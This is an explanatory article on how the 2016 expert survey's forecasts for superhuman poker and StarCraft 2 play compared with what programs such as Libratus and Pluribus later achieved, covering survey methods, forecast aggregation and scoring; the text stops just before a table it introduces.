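# How expert forecasts of superhuman poker and StarCraft play fared

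## Which games were forecast, and where did AI stand in 2016?

In May and June 2016, 352 machine learning researchers answered a survey about when artificial intelligence would be able to do various things that people can do. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The survey's 32 narrow milestones included playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker and beating the best human players at the video game StarCraft 2. Researchers expected both within a few years, so these forecasts were among the earliest in the survey that anyone could check.

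People who later checked the forecasts disagree about how accurate they were. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, marks the poker forecast exactly right because the surveyed researchers gave even odds for 2019, the year a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, use the same survey and program but put the even-odds date in the middle of 2021, which would mean the researchers expected the milestone about two years too late. Alexander finds that the researchers expected the StarCraft milestone too early, since their even-odds date passed before any program had met it. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, first counted StarCraft as achieved but reversed that verdict within days.

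Graders have called this pair of forecasts correct, too optimistic and too pessimistic. Most of the disagreement comes from how they combine the researchers' answers and how literally they read the milestone. Very little concerns how the programs played. To follow the dispute, a reader needs to know how the two games work, what programs could already do in mid-2016, and how to grade a probability forecast.

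### Poker

In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt face up in three stages. Players bet before the first stage and after each stage. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise. The remaining player with the best five-card hand wins the pot. If everyone else folds, the last player wins it without showing a card. In *limit* hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, while in *no-limit* hold'em a player may bet any amount up to all their chips.

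Suppose two players reach the last betting round with 100 chips in the pot, and the first bets 100. The second has a middling pair, which beats a bluff but not a strong hand. Calling costs 100 chips and wins 200 if the first player is bluffing, so calling is profitable on average if more than a third of such bets are bluffs. The second player can't tell from the cards on the table whether they are. The first player could hold any of 990 two-card hands, and the right decision depends on what that player would have done with each of them.

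The first player has a similar problem in deciding how often to bluff. A bluff risks 100 chips to win 100, so it makes money on average if the second player folds more than half the time. If the first player never bluffs, their strong hands won't get called, but if they bluff constantly, the second player will keep calling. Suppose the first player bets only with sure winners or pure bluffs. Then neither player can gain by changing strategy when a third of the bets are bluffs and the second player calls half the time. Both players have to mix their choices unpredictably in these proportions.

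Hold'em is an *imperfect-information game*, meaning that players, unlike those in chess or Go, cannot see everything relevant to their decisions. A chess program can search forward from the current position and evaluate the possible replies without considering how the opponent plays in other positions. A poker program cannot treat a hand in isolation like that, because the value of a bet depends on all the other hands with which the same player would have made it. Bluffing follows from this mathematics. A developer of the later poker program Libratus told Fortune (2017) that the team did not program bluffing in, and that the strategy the algorithm produced from the rules of the game included bluffs.

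Hidden information makes two-player limit hold'em much harder for computers than checkers, according to the University of Alberta (2015), even though this small form of poker has fewer possible situations. The university's researchers solved checkers in 2007 but needed until 2015 to nearly solve the poker game.

The format of play matters too. Researchers have mostly tested their programs at *heads-up* (two-player) no-limit hold'em, in long matches against the same few professionals. Over tens of thousands of hands, much of the luck averages out. The World Series of Poker is a festival of tournaments in several kinds of poker. Its Main Event is a no-limit hold'em tournament with thousands of entrants, and the poker world treats the winner as world champion. Entrants sit at tables of about nine, and the compulsory opening bets rise over the days. Anyone who runs out of chips is eliminated,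 and the last player left wins.

In the Main Event, a program built for the two-player match would face several opponents in each hand instead of one, and many of them would be amateurs. The balanced strategy in the example above protects a player against a strong opponent, but it does not win as much as possible from a weak one. Luck also matters far more in a single tournament than in a long match, so even the best player in the field will usually not win. "Well enough to win" is therefore an awkward standard, because many competent players are good enough to win the Main Event in some year, and winning it once would not prove much about a program.

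### StarCraft 2

StarCraft 2 is a real-time strategy game, usually played one against one. Each player gathers resources, builds a base, researches technology and raises an army to destroy the other's base. Both players act continuously instead of taking turns. Their speed is commonly measured in *actions per minute* (APM), the number of commands a player gives each minute. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, reports that a very fast human can average well over 300 APM for several minutes and exceed 600 APM in five-second bursts.

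In StarCraft, a player sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. The rest is hidden by what players call the fog of war, so a player has to send a unit to see what the opponent is doing.

StarCraft players must act on incomplete information about their opponents. The milestone description that Grace and colleagues gave their respondents mentioned this, listing the partial visibility of enemies and the preparation of hidden surprise attacks. For example, a player might send a worker to scout the opponent's base early in the game, although the worker gathers nothing while it travels and may not come back. If it finds fewer military buildings than expected, the opponent may have put everything into the economy, and the player should attack now or expand as well. But the missing buildings may instead be hidden elsewhere on the map, with an attack two minutes away, in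 which case the player needs defences at once. If the player builds defences and no attack comes, the player may stay behind for the rest of the game. The opponent also expects a scout and can arrange the base with that in mind.

This is the same kind of problem as the poker bet, but harder to enumerate. In hold'em, a program can assign a probability to each of the 990 pairs, whereas nobody can list everything a StarCraft opponent might be building, where, and for what purpose. The number of possible commands at any moment is also enormous, and the game continues while a program computes its next move. However, a computer does not get tired or miss a click, which may be a large advantage in a game that rewards speed. A large part of the later argument about StarCraft concerned how much of this advantage a program should be allowed to use.

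### What programs could do by June 2016

Computers had already beaten top human players at chess and Go, which have no hidden information. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In March 2016, less than two months before the survey opened, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. According to Nautilus, that win came ten years earlier than many researchers had expected. This recent example of experts underrating a game-playing program may have led respondents to forecast earlier dates, though the survey did not test this.

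In January 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had "essentially weakly solved" two-player limit hold'em poker. Michael Bowling, who led the work, explains "essentially" by imagining someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and always finds the most damaging reply to the program's strategy. After about 61 million hands, that person still could not be sure of being ahead.

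No program had yet shown superhuman play in no-limit poker. In a match that ended on 8 May 2015, four of the world's top ten heads-up players played 80,000 hands against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, and finished $732,713 ahead in play money. *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), the university's announcement, called the result a statistical tie because a lead of that size could still have come from luck. Card Player's *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World's Top Bot* instead reported a human win by more than 7,300 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). Doug Polk, one of the four, thought Claudico was good but not top-notch. Its successor, Baby Tartanian8, then swept the no-limit categories of an annual poker competition, but only against other programs, as UC San Diego's *Carnegie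 Mellon "Baby Tartanian8" Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition* reported.

StarCraft 2 programs were far below this level. Korzekwa describes simple bots that for years had been able to control dozens of units individually in battle, which no human can do, but still could not win a match against a highly skilled player. DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced a joint StarCraft 2 research project in November 2016, some months after the survey closed.

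The two forecasts therefore rested on different evidence. Respondents forecasting poker could extrapolate from a close match a year earlier and steady improvement since. No StarCraft match had been comparably close, and respondents had to guess both how hard the game would be and how soon a large laboratory would take it seriously.

### How to mark a forecast

A forecast about when something will happen is best thought of as a curve that gives, for every future date, the probability that the event will have happened by then. The curve can therefore never fall. A forecaster in 2016 might give an event a 10% chance of having happened by 2018, 50% by 2021 and 90% by 2030. The *50% date* in this example is 2021, when the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. As Alexander puts it, a forecaster who names such a date expects to be too early about as often as too late.

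A group's 50% date has to be computed from its members' answers. One can take the median answer, or fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. These methods can give different dates, which is how a single survey can yield both 2019 and mid-2021 as the 50% date for poker.

A forecast is *too optimistic* if it predicts that AI will reach a milestone sooner than it does, and *too pessimistic* if it predicts that AI will reach it later. The terms describe only speed, so a person who dreads a capability and expects it next year is an optimist in this sense. If the 50% date passes and AI has not reached the milestone, the forecast already counts as too optimistic, though we don't yet know by how much. Neither label implies bad judgement. In the example above, an event in 2024 would make the forecaster three years too optimistic but would still fall well within the forecaster's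 range.

Before any of this, someone has to *resolve* the question, which means deciding under its wording whether the event happened, and when. The Claudico match shows how hard this can be even with a complete record of play. If the question was whether the professionals would beat the program, one judge could count the chips and resolve it as yes, while another could require statistical significance and resolve it as no. The 2016 survey asked when milestones would be *feasible*, meaning that a leading laboratory could reach them within a year if it chose to. This is harder to resolve, because a milestone can become feasible without anyone attempting it. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers again in 2019, they asked instead when milestones would be achieved and made public, to make resolution easier.

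Analysts often grade sets of forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For example, a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, and choosing probabilities at random scores about 0.33. Levermore gives the researchers a score of 0.21 across all 32 milestones, which is better than always saying 50%, but not by much.

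A forecast of exactly 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Levermore graded the forecasts as they stood five and a half years after the survey, rounding down to the nearest probability that the survey had asked about, which for StarCraft was 50%. His reversal on StarCraft therefore didn't change the overall score. The researchers' score did worsen from 0.19 to 0.21 when he revised the post on 3 March 2023, but only because he also changed his judgment on another milestone, programs that explain their own moves in games. The researchers had given it only a 10% chance by then, and he now judged that it had happened.

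## What did the 2016 survey respondents predict?

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran the 2016 survey with three academic colleagues. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. The team left the subject out of the invitation to avoid disproportionately attracting people with strong views about AI, and promised $250 to one respondent in ten. Grace and colleagues also compared the respondents with a sample of nonrespondents and considered the differences small. On average, the respondents had spent fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1) and had fewer citations (about 2,700 against 4,500).

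The respondents were machine learning experts, but probably few had worked on poker or StarCraft. The survey software gave each person four of the 32 tasks at random. The tasks were on the fifth of seven pages, in a questionnaire that the team expected to take about 12 minutes. The forecasts are therefore quick guesses by well-informed people who probably didn't look up how the latest poker programs were doing.

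In the survey, 37 people answered about poker and 24 about StarCraft, which had the fewest answers of the 32 tasks. If all 352 people had answered for four tasks each, the average would have been 44 answers per task.

### The wording of the questions

The team divided the respondents into two groups. One group answered *fixed-probabilities questions*: in how many years will this task be feasible with a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance? The other group answered *fixed-years questions*: how likely is it that this task will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years? Either way, a respondent supplies three points on a single rising curve, so someone with a settled view should describe the same curve in both versions. (Grace and colleagues' paper gives the middle horizon as 25 years, but it is 20 in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire.)

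Both groups read the same task descriptions. The poker description is one sentence: "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker." It does not specify which of the series' many tournaments the program would have to win, or how often.

The StarCraft description is more specific. The program must "beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time" when "given a video of the screen". The video condition makes the task harder because the program has to pick out what matters from the picture, as a human player does, whereas programs can often get a list of units and their positions directly from the game's software. The description sets no limit on how fast the program may issue commands.

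Readers who know the survey only from the paper may never have seen the video condition. In the paper's table of milestones, the StarCraft description breaks off after "at least 50" and continues with the description of the game. This is probably a typesetting error. Researchers write most such papers in LaTeX, which treats a percent sign as the start of a comment and doesn't print the rest of that line.

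The survey counted a task as "feasible" if a leading lab could do it within a year, even if no lab had done it yet. A forecast can therefore be right even if the task is completed later than the forecast date. For example, if a task became feasible in June 2019 and a leading lab started work on it that day, the lab might not finish until spring 2020, but a forecast of June 2019 would still be exactly right. Levermore allowed for this by grading the forecasts as of a year before the time of writing.

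### The median answers

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answer to each question, meaning the middle one when the answers are put in order. These are the medians for the fixed-probabilities questions, with dates counted from June 2016:

| Chance that the task is feasible | Poker | StarCraft 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year (June 2017) | 2 years (June 2018) |
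| 50% | 3 years (June 2019) | 5 years (June 2021) |
| 90% | 5.5 years (December 2021) | 10 years (June 2026) |

For the fixed-years questions, the medians are the same for both games:

| Feasible within | Poker | StarCraft 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years (June 2026) | 70% | 70% |
| 20 years (June 2036) | 90% | 90% |
| 50 years (June 2066) | 99% | 99% |

Each column is based on very few respondents. Zhang and colleagues, who reanalysed the 2016 answers, count 20 people for poker in the fixed-probabilities group and 17 in the fixed-years group. For StarCraft, each group had 12.

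Zhang and colleagues' medians match the tables above except for the fixed-years StarCraft answers, where they are 55%, 85% and 97% instead of 70%, 90% and 99%. Neither source explains the difference. It could come from a single answer that only one analysis included. With 12 answers, the median is halfway between the sixth and the seventh. If those were 40% and 70%, the median would be 55%, and one more answer of 70% or higher would raise it to 70%. I would not put much weight on either figure.

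Individual answers varied a lot. In the fixed-probabilities group, the middle half of the 50% dates for poker ran from two to five years. At least one person answered zero years even for the 90% chance, and so thought poker was almost certainly feasible already. In the fixed-years group, at least one person gave poker no chance within 20 years. For StarCraft, the 50% dates ran from two to 60 years. The 60-year answer alone adds five years to the average of the 12 answers, which is 10.8 years compared with a median of five, so medians are the better summary here.

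### The gap between the two groups

The two groups' answers for poker cannot both describe what researchers in general believed. The fixed-probabilities group put the chance at 90% within 5.5 years, while the fixed-years group put it at only 70% within ten years and did not reach 90% until 20 years. The StarCraft answers can be compared more directly because both groups gave one for June 2026. The median was 90% in one group and 70% in the other, or 55% by Zhang and colleagues' count.

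The gap in the poker answers probably comes from the way of asking rather than chance, even though the groups were small. About three quarters of the fixed-probabilities group gave a 90% date of ten years or less, while about three quarters of the fixed-years group gave a probability of 80% or less for the same ten years. The groups overlap too little for one or two unusual people to account for the gap. The evidence is weaker for StarCraft, where each group had 12 people.

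AI Impacts reports that people consistently gave later forecasts in the fixed-years version, both in this survey and in earlier trials with members of the public. For example, when asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the fixed-probabilities group gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance, but the fixed-years group gave only a 30% chance within 40 years. Levermore disputes the word "consistently" because, in a sample of ten of the narrow tasks, the fixed-years forecasts were later for five, the same for three and earlier for two. Poker and StarCraft follow the most common pattern, with later forecasts in the fixed-years version.

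Grace and colleagues found earlier reports of the same effect in forecasting research, but no clear guidance on which version of the question to trust, so they averaged the two. The fixed-years version suits these two games poorly because its earliest horizon is ten years, and most of the other group thought success at both games was more likely than not well before then. A respondent who expected poker to take two years could only show this by giving a very high probability for 2026.

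### How the paper combined the answers

Grace and colleagues' headline estimates are a 50% chance of superhuman play within 3.6 years for poker and 6 years for StarCraft. These estimates are not among the medians above because the team calculated them differently, using everyone's answers from both versions.

The first step was to turn each person's three points into a full curve. Grace and colleagues used the *gamma distribution*, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Two numbers determine each curve: a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, which is in years here. The probability that the event has happened by time *t* is

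F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx,

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the probability approach 100% as *t* grows. A computer searches for the *k* and *θ* that bring the curve closest to the person's three points, by making the sum of the squared gaps as small as possible. Two adjustable numbers usually can't fit three points exactly, so the curve passes near them.

The team then averaged the individual curves by taking the mean of their probabilities for each future date. The combined 50% date is when this mean reaches 50%.

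An example with two imaginary respondents shows what the averaging does. Suppose Ann gives the fixed-probabilities medians for poker, which are 1, 3 and 5.5 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. A gamma curve with shape 3 and scale 1.08 years fits these well, giving probabilities of 7%, 53% and 88% at those times. Suppose Ben gives the fixed-years medians, which are 70%, 90% and 99%. A gamma curve with shape 1 and scale 8.3 years gives 70%, 91% and 99.8%. Ben never named a 50% date, but his curve reaches 50% at about 5.8 years, almost twice as long as Ann's.

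After 3.6 years, Ann's curve has reached 65% and Ben's 35%, which average to 50%. The pair's combined forecast is therefore 3.6 years, the same as in the paper. The exact match is partly luck, since Grace and colleagues averaged 37 curves, not two. But the example shows why their figure for poker is later than three years. It includes the people who answered the fixed-years questions, whose curves rise more slowly.

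The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of curve. The fixed-years group made no predictions for dates before June 2026, so their curves' values for 2019 and 2021 come entirely from the gamma formula. The formula also assumes that the event will happen eventually, as Zhang and colleagues point out, although a respondent may think it never will.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to each person's answers but combined the curves differently. They drew a single curve using the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter. They preferred this method because earlier research had found it more accurate and because extreme answers affect it less. It gave mid-2021 for poker.

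This method can produce a date some way from the middle respondent's. The average wait in a gamma curve is the shape times the scale. If three people have shapes of 4, 1 and 5 and scales of 0.5, 3 and 2 years, their average waits are 2, 3 and 10 years. The median shape of 4 and the median scale of 2 years give an average wait of 8 years, although the middle person's is 3. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether something like this affected the poker date, but the possibility is a reason for caution with a small group.

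### Why retellings give different years

People quote several different figures from the survey, and "median" can mean two things. In AI Impacts' tables, it is the middle person's answer. In the paper's table of milestones, it is the point where the averaged curve reaches 50%, according to AI Impacts' note on the paper. A reader who sees "median: 3.6 years" could easily mistake it for the middle answer, which was three years.

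| Figure | Where it comes from | Date, counted from June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Poker, 3 years | Median of the fixed-probabilities answers | June 2019 |
| Poker, 3.6 years | Average of all respondents' curves | January 2020 |
| Poker, about 5 years | Curve with the median shape and scale | Mid-2021 |
| StarCraft 2, 5 years | Median of the fixed-probabilities answers | June 2021 |
| StarCraft 2, 6 years | Average of all respondents' curves | June 2022 |

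Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, used the three-year figure in a later blog post, *Atari early*, and gave the year as 2019. Lubin's news article for Inverse, *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything*, used the combined figures, giving four years for poker (rounded up from 3.6) and six for StarCraft. It shortened the StarCraft task to beating "us" and did not mention the video condition or the best players.

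Rounding can move the poker date by a further year. The respondents answered in the middle of 2016, so a forecast of 3.6 years points to January 2020. Adding 3.6 to 2016 gives 2019.6, which wrongly suggests the summer of 2019, while rounding to four years and counting from June 2016 gives June 2020. A date of 2020 in a table therefore comes from the combined figure, while 2019 may come from the three-year median or from dropping the decimal in 2019.6. Poker programs improved quickly between 2017 and 2019, so a shift of seven months can turn a forecast from early to late, though it would not matter for a forecast about the 2060s.

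### Reading a probability between two points

Checking a forecast often requires a probability for a date the survey did not cover. The simplest way to estimate it is to draw a straight line between the two nearest points, which is called *linear interpolation*.

Take StarCraft in December 2019, 3.5 years after the survey. The fixed-probabilities medians are 10% at two years and 50% at five years. The date is 1.5 years into a gap of three years, so it is halfway along, and the probability is halfway between 10% and 50%:

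10% + (50% − 10%) × (3.5 − 2) / (5 − 2) = 30%.

Fitting a gamma curve, the more elaborate method, gives nearly the same result. A curve with shape 3 and scale 1.87 years passes almost exactly through all three StarCraft medians and reaches 29% at 3.5 years.

Rounding down instead, as Levermore did, gives a StarCraft forecast of 10% for December 2019, as if the respondents had expected no progress since June 2018. Levermore acknowledges that this makes the forecasts look more conservative than they were and penalises them unfairly. The effect depends on the date. At 5.5 years, when Levermore graded the forecasts, it is small for StarCraft, where rounding down gives 50% and interpolation gives 54%. For poker, 5.5 years is the median 90% date, so no rounding is needed.

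Interpolation works less well for the fixed-years answers. Estimating a probability for December 2019 from them requires a starting point, and the natural choice is 0% in June 2016. With 70% at ten years, a straight line then gives 24.5% after 3.5 years. Ben's gamma curve has almost the same value at ten years but gives 34% after 3.5 years, because it rises fastest at the beginning. The fixed-probabilities medians are therefore better to interpolate for dates before June 2026. But before the 10% date and after the 90% date, there is no second point to draw a line to, so we know only that the probability was below 10% or above 90%, respectively.

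## When did AI meet the poker forecast?

Between November 2016 and mid-2019, three programs beat professional players at no-limit hold'em. DeepStack and Libratus won two-player matches within eight months of the survey. The median forecast gave less than a 10% chance of reaching the milestone that soon. Pluribus won six-player games in 2019, almost exactly on the median 50% date. None of the three played a tournament, so the size of the forecast's error depends on which of these results, if any, counts as playing "well enough to win the World Series of Poker".

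The margins below are in big blinds won or lost per 100 hands. A strong professional wins about 5, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that sells poker training. In the two-player game, someone who folds every hand loses 75. Claudico lost to the professionals in 2015 by about 9.

### The two-player matches

In *DeepStack* (2017), Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues report that 33 professionals from 17 countries played their program online between 7 November and 12 December 2016. DeepStack won 49 big blinds per 100 hands over 44,852 hands. Luck explains little of this margin. The researchers used a method called AIVAT to estimate and subtract the effects of the cards and the program's own random choices, and the adjusted margin was 48.6, more than 20 standard deviations from zero.

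The opponents are the weak point in this evidence. Players qualified by describing themselves as professionals when they registered. The team asked each to play 3,000 hands, but only 11 finished, and only the top three of those won prizes, so a player who had fallen behind had little reason to concentrate. The 11 finishers lost at a rate of 39 big blinds per 100 hands. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The eleventh lost at an estimated 7 big blinds per 100 hands, which could have been chance.

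Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University, object in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the two-player game. They were rivals of the DeepStack team, but DeepStack's margin of victory supports their objection. It won at ten times the rate of a strong professional, so its opponents were probably playing a form of poker they didn't know well.

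Libratus faced harder opposition. From 11 to 30 January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, leading specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. The four shared $200,000, of which $120,000 depended on their results. Libratus won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and beat each of them. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, meaning a program no better than its opponents would do this well about once in 5,000 matches.

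The program also improved during the match. Each night it computed responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most, so a gap they found in its strategy one day might be fixed by the next. This seems fair, since human players also study between sessions.

Libratus's match ended about seven months after the survey. The median 10% date was a year after the survey, so the median respondent put the chance of success by the end of the match below 10%. DeepStack's matches ended a month earlier, so they also came before the 10% date. Libratus won almost two and a half years before the median 50% date of June 2019. If a two-player win counts, the researchers were clearly too pessimistic, although events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

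But a two-player win probably isn't enough, because the Main Event comes down to two players only at the very end.

### The six-player matches

Two-player poker has a balanced strategy, like the mixture of bluffs and strong hands in the first section's example, that cannot lose on average whatever the opponent does. Adding players makes the game bigger and also removes that guarantee.

Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any evenly spaced arrangement is stable, but there are infinitely many, so players who each pick their own will probably end up unevenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to build a six-player poker program that consistently beats professionals, a goal that only experiment could confirm.

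Pluribus played professionals in two experiments. In the first, one copy of the program played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million at poker. Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. In the second, five copies played against a single professional. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, who won the Main Event in 2000, each played 5,000 hands and between them lost an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. The copies could not deliberately collude against the human because they had no information about who their opponents were.

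These margins are smaller than Libratus's and less certain. The p-values are 0.028 and 0.014, from one-tailed tests, which check only whether the program was winning. Moravčík and colleagues used a two-tailed test for DeepStack, which also allows for the opposite result and doubles the p-value. On a two-tailed test, the first Pluribus experiment would have a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 5% threshold. But combining the two experiments by a standard method (Stouffer's) gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.002. Pluribus was almost certainly better than break-even, but we can't tell from these hands by how much.

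The result also depends heavily on AIVAT, the luck adjustment. In the supplement to *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) say that it cuts the variance about ninefold. Without it, the standard error in the first experiment would have been about 7.5, and a win of 4.8 would not have been statistically significant.

Alexander mentions that Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion. That champion, Ferguson, lost 2.5 big blinds per 100 hands over 5,000 hands, but the p-value was 0.107, so his loss does not establish that Pluribus was the better player. The evidence that it was better comes from the pooled results.

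The paper appeared on 11 July 2019, about 3.1 years after the survey. Interpolating between the median 50% and 90% dates gives the probability for that day:

50% + (90% − 50%) × (3.1 − 3) / (5.5 − 3) ≈ 52%.

The journal had received the paper on 31 May, so the matches were over slightly before the 50% date of June 2019. Pluribus came six months before the survey paper's combined estimate of January 2020 and two years before Zhang and colleagues' estimate of mid-2021.

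### Which poker, and against whom?

All three judges who graded the milestones for Alexander ruled that Pluribus had met the poker milestone. Katja Grace was less sure in 2020, because the World Series includes several kinds of poker. She did not know whether Omaha (a relative of hold'em with more private cards) or seven-card stud would be difficult for a program that had mastered hold'em.

Readers who replied thought the other games were a minor obstacle. Stud has fixed bet sizes, like the limit hold'em that Bowling and colleagues had nearly solved, and Omaha limits bets to the size of the pot. They did see one difficulty, which was that the top poker programs needed a lot of human fine-tuning to learn a new variant. In any case, "win the World Series of Poker" most naturally means winning the Main Event, which is a hold'em tournament.

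Two other replies are harder to dismiss. One is that winning means beating tables of nine or ten players, and Pluribus had only played at tables of six. The other is that the programs never exploit weak players. Any professional will adjust to take advantage of someone who plays 95% of their hands, but Pluribus plays the same fixed strategy against everyone.

Weak players' mistakes lose them money even against an opponent who ignores their habits, so Pluribus would probably have won more from amateurs than it did from professionals. But a top professional might have won even more from them, which means Pluribus could have been a strong entrant in a field full of amateurs without being the strongest.

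### Why winning is a poor test

The 2019 Main Event was under way when the Pluribus paper appeared. Card Player counted 8,569 entries, so the average entrant's chance of winning was 1 in 8,569, or about 0.012%. Suppose a program, or a person, has ten times that chance:

10 / 8,569 ≈ 0.12%, or about 1 in 857.

If this player entered every year for 50 years against similar fields, they would have about a 6% chance of winning at least once. If 86 of the entrants were this good, one of them would win only about one year in ten. To have an even chance of winning in a single year, a player would need to be more than 4,000 times as likely to win as the average entrant. The 2019 winner, Hossein Ensan, said of the final duel that "you need cards", and that luck had been on his side.

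A program that entered the Main Event and lost would therefore have shown almost nothing. "Well enough to win" could mean anything from having some chance of winning, which a mediocre program might already have had in 2016, to winning reliably, which no human can do. Most respondents probably took it to mean playing as well as the best humans, which the StarCraft task explicitly requires.

### What a tournament changes

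In the matches against all three programs, stacks were reset before every hand. Pluribus and its opponents each started with 100 big blinds. In a tournament, stacks carry over from hand to hand and the blinds rise. Ensan started with 60,000 chips and finished with all 514,140,000, according to KTNV's *50th World Series of Poker wraps up with $10 million winner*. *Empirical Validation of the Independent Chip Model* (2025) notes that research on poker programs has generally ignored these changing stacks.

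Chips are also worth different amounts at different times. Ensan ended with every chip in the tournament but only $10 million of the $80.5 million prize pool, because 1,286 players won prizes. Tournament players therefore use the *independent chip model*, a formula that converts chips into expected prize money. It assumes that each player's chance of finishing first equals their share of the chips. It calculates the chances for each lower place in the same way, after excluding the players assumed to have finished higher.

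Consider three players with equal stacks and prizes of $750,000, $250,000 and nothing. Li and Huang (2026) use this prize structure in *ICM Out!*, a study of tournament strategy. Each stack is worth $333,333. If one player bets everything and another calls, the winner of the hand will hold two thirds of the chips, which are worth

2/3 × $750,000 + 1/3 × $250,000 = $583,333.

The loser gets nothing. Ignoring the blinds, calling is profitable only if the caller's chance of winning the hand is above 333,333 / 583,333, or 57%. In an ordinary game, where chips are money, any chance above 50% would be enough.

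Pluribus played for chips, so in a spot like this it would call too often and lose prize money. But the survey asked only about winning the tournament. In the independent chip model, doubling a stack doubles the chance of finishing first, so a program that plays for chips is already playing to win. For the Main Event, Pluribus mainly needed practice with stacks other than 100 big blinds and with more opponents.

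### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published a test in which a program plays professionals at full tables under tournament conditions. One reason is that researchers moved on. After Pluribus, Noam Brown said the team would "close the books on poker now, because this was the final milestone" (quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Fold*). The lack of a later match is therefore only weak evidence that programs would fail one.

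The closest thing to a tournament program in these years is GTO Wizard AI, the agent behind the company's training product. Provost and colleagues say it can play against several opponents, with varying stacks and under tournament rules, but they published results only for the two-player game. There it beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. If the company's description is right, a program that can play the Main Event exists, but its strength there is unknown.

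Li and Huang studied a tiny tournament, with three players who could only go all-in or fold. They found that the standard independent chip model leaves out the value of a player's seat and the pressure that a big stack puts on a small one. In a tournament with $1 million in prizes, a strategy that accounted for both earned $214 more per hand than one based on that model. The opponents were other programs, including two language models, so the study provides little evidence of how a program would do against champions.

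General language models play worse than the specialised programs. Provost and colleagues had 14 of them play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, and all of them lost. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4 had lost 136, about twice as many as a player who always folds. GPT-5.3's loss rate is close to the 14.7 at which four human specialists lost to Libratus, but the comparison overstates its skill because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents and so does not exploit predictable play. Provost and colleagues think the language models are predictable enough for a good human to exploit. GPT-5.3 also misread the suits of its own cards in about 2% of hands.

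Other tests had language models play each other. In *Game Arena* (2026), Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues ran 900,000 two-player hands between ten models, resetting stacks after each hand. *Poker Arena* (2026) covers 50 actual tournaments between seven models, but only 1,000 hands in total, far too few to separate skill from luck. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* reports that language models cannot compete with traditional poker algorithms, partly because their actions depart from their own reasoning.

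The 2016 survey asked about AI of any kind, so the failings of language models in 2026 do not change the verdict on its forecast, which is based on what a specialised program did in 2019. Newer models may well play better, but they would come too late to affect the date.

### What "feasible" adds

The dates so far are those of public results, whereas the survey asked when a leading lab could do the task within a year. Since Pluribus was finished by July 2019, the task was feasible by July 2018 at the latest. The median forecast gave that date a probability of about

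10% + (50% − 10%) × (2.1 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 32%.

Superhuman poker may have been feasible even earlier, because Pluribus needed so little computing power that any large lab could have afforded it in 2016. Brown and Sandholm computed its basic strategy in eight days on one 64-core server, which they estimate would cost about $144 in cloud computing. During play it ran on two processors, while AlphaGo had used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips against Lee Sedol.

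The labs lacked the method. Brown and Sandholm give most of the credit to a way of searching only part of the way through a hand, which they estimate cut the computing and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000. They first published a two-player version in 2018. Pluribus needed so little computing that a lab with the right idea could have built it sooner, but a lab starting in early 2017 would not necessarily have found the idea within a year.

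The same definition makes the strictest reading of the milestone, which requires success in full-table tournaments, easier to meet. After Pluribus, a large lab could probably have added three seats and trained on different stack sizes in less than a year, although no published match confirms this.

The table shows how far each reading puts the milestone from the three 50% dates. "Early" means that AI got there before the date.

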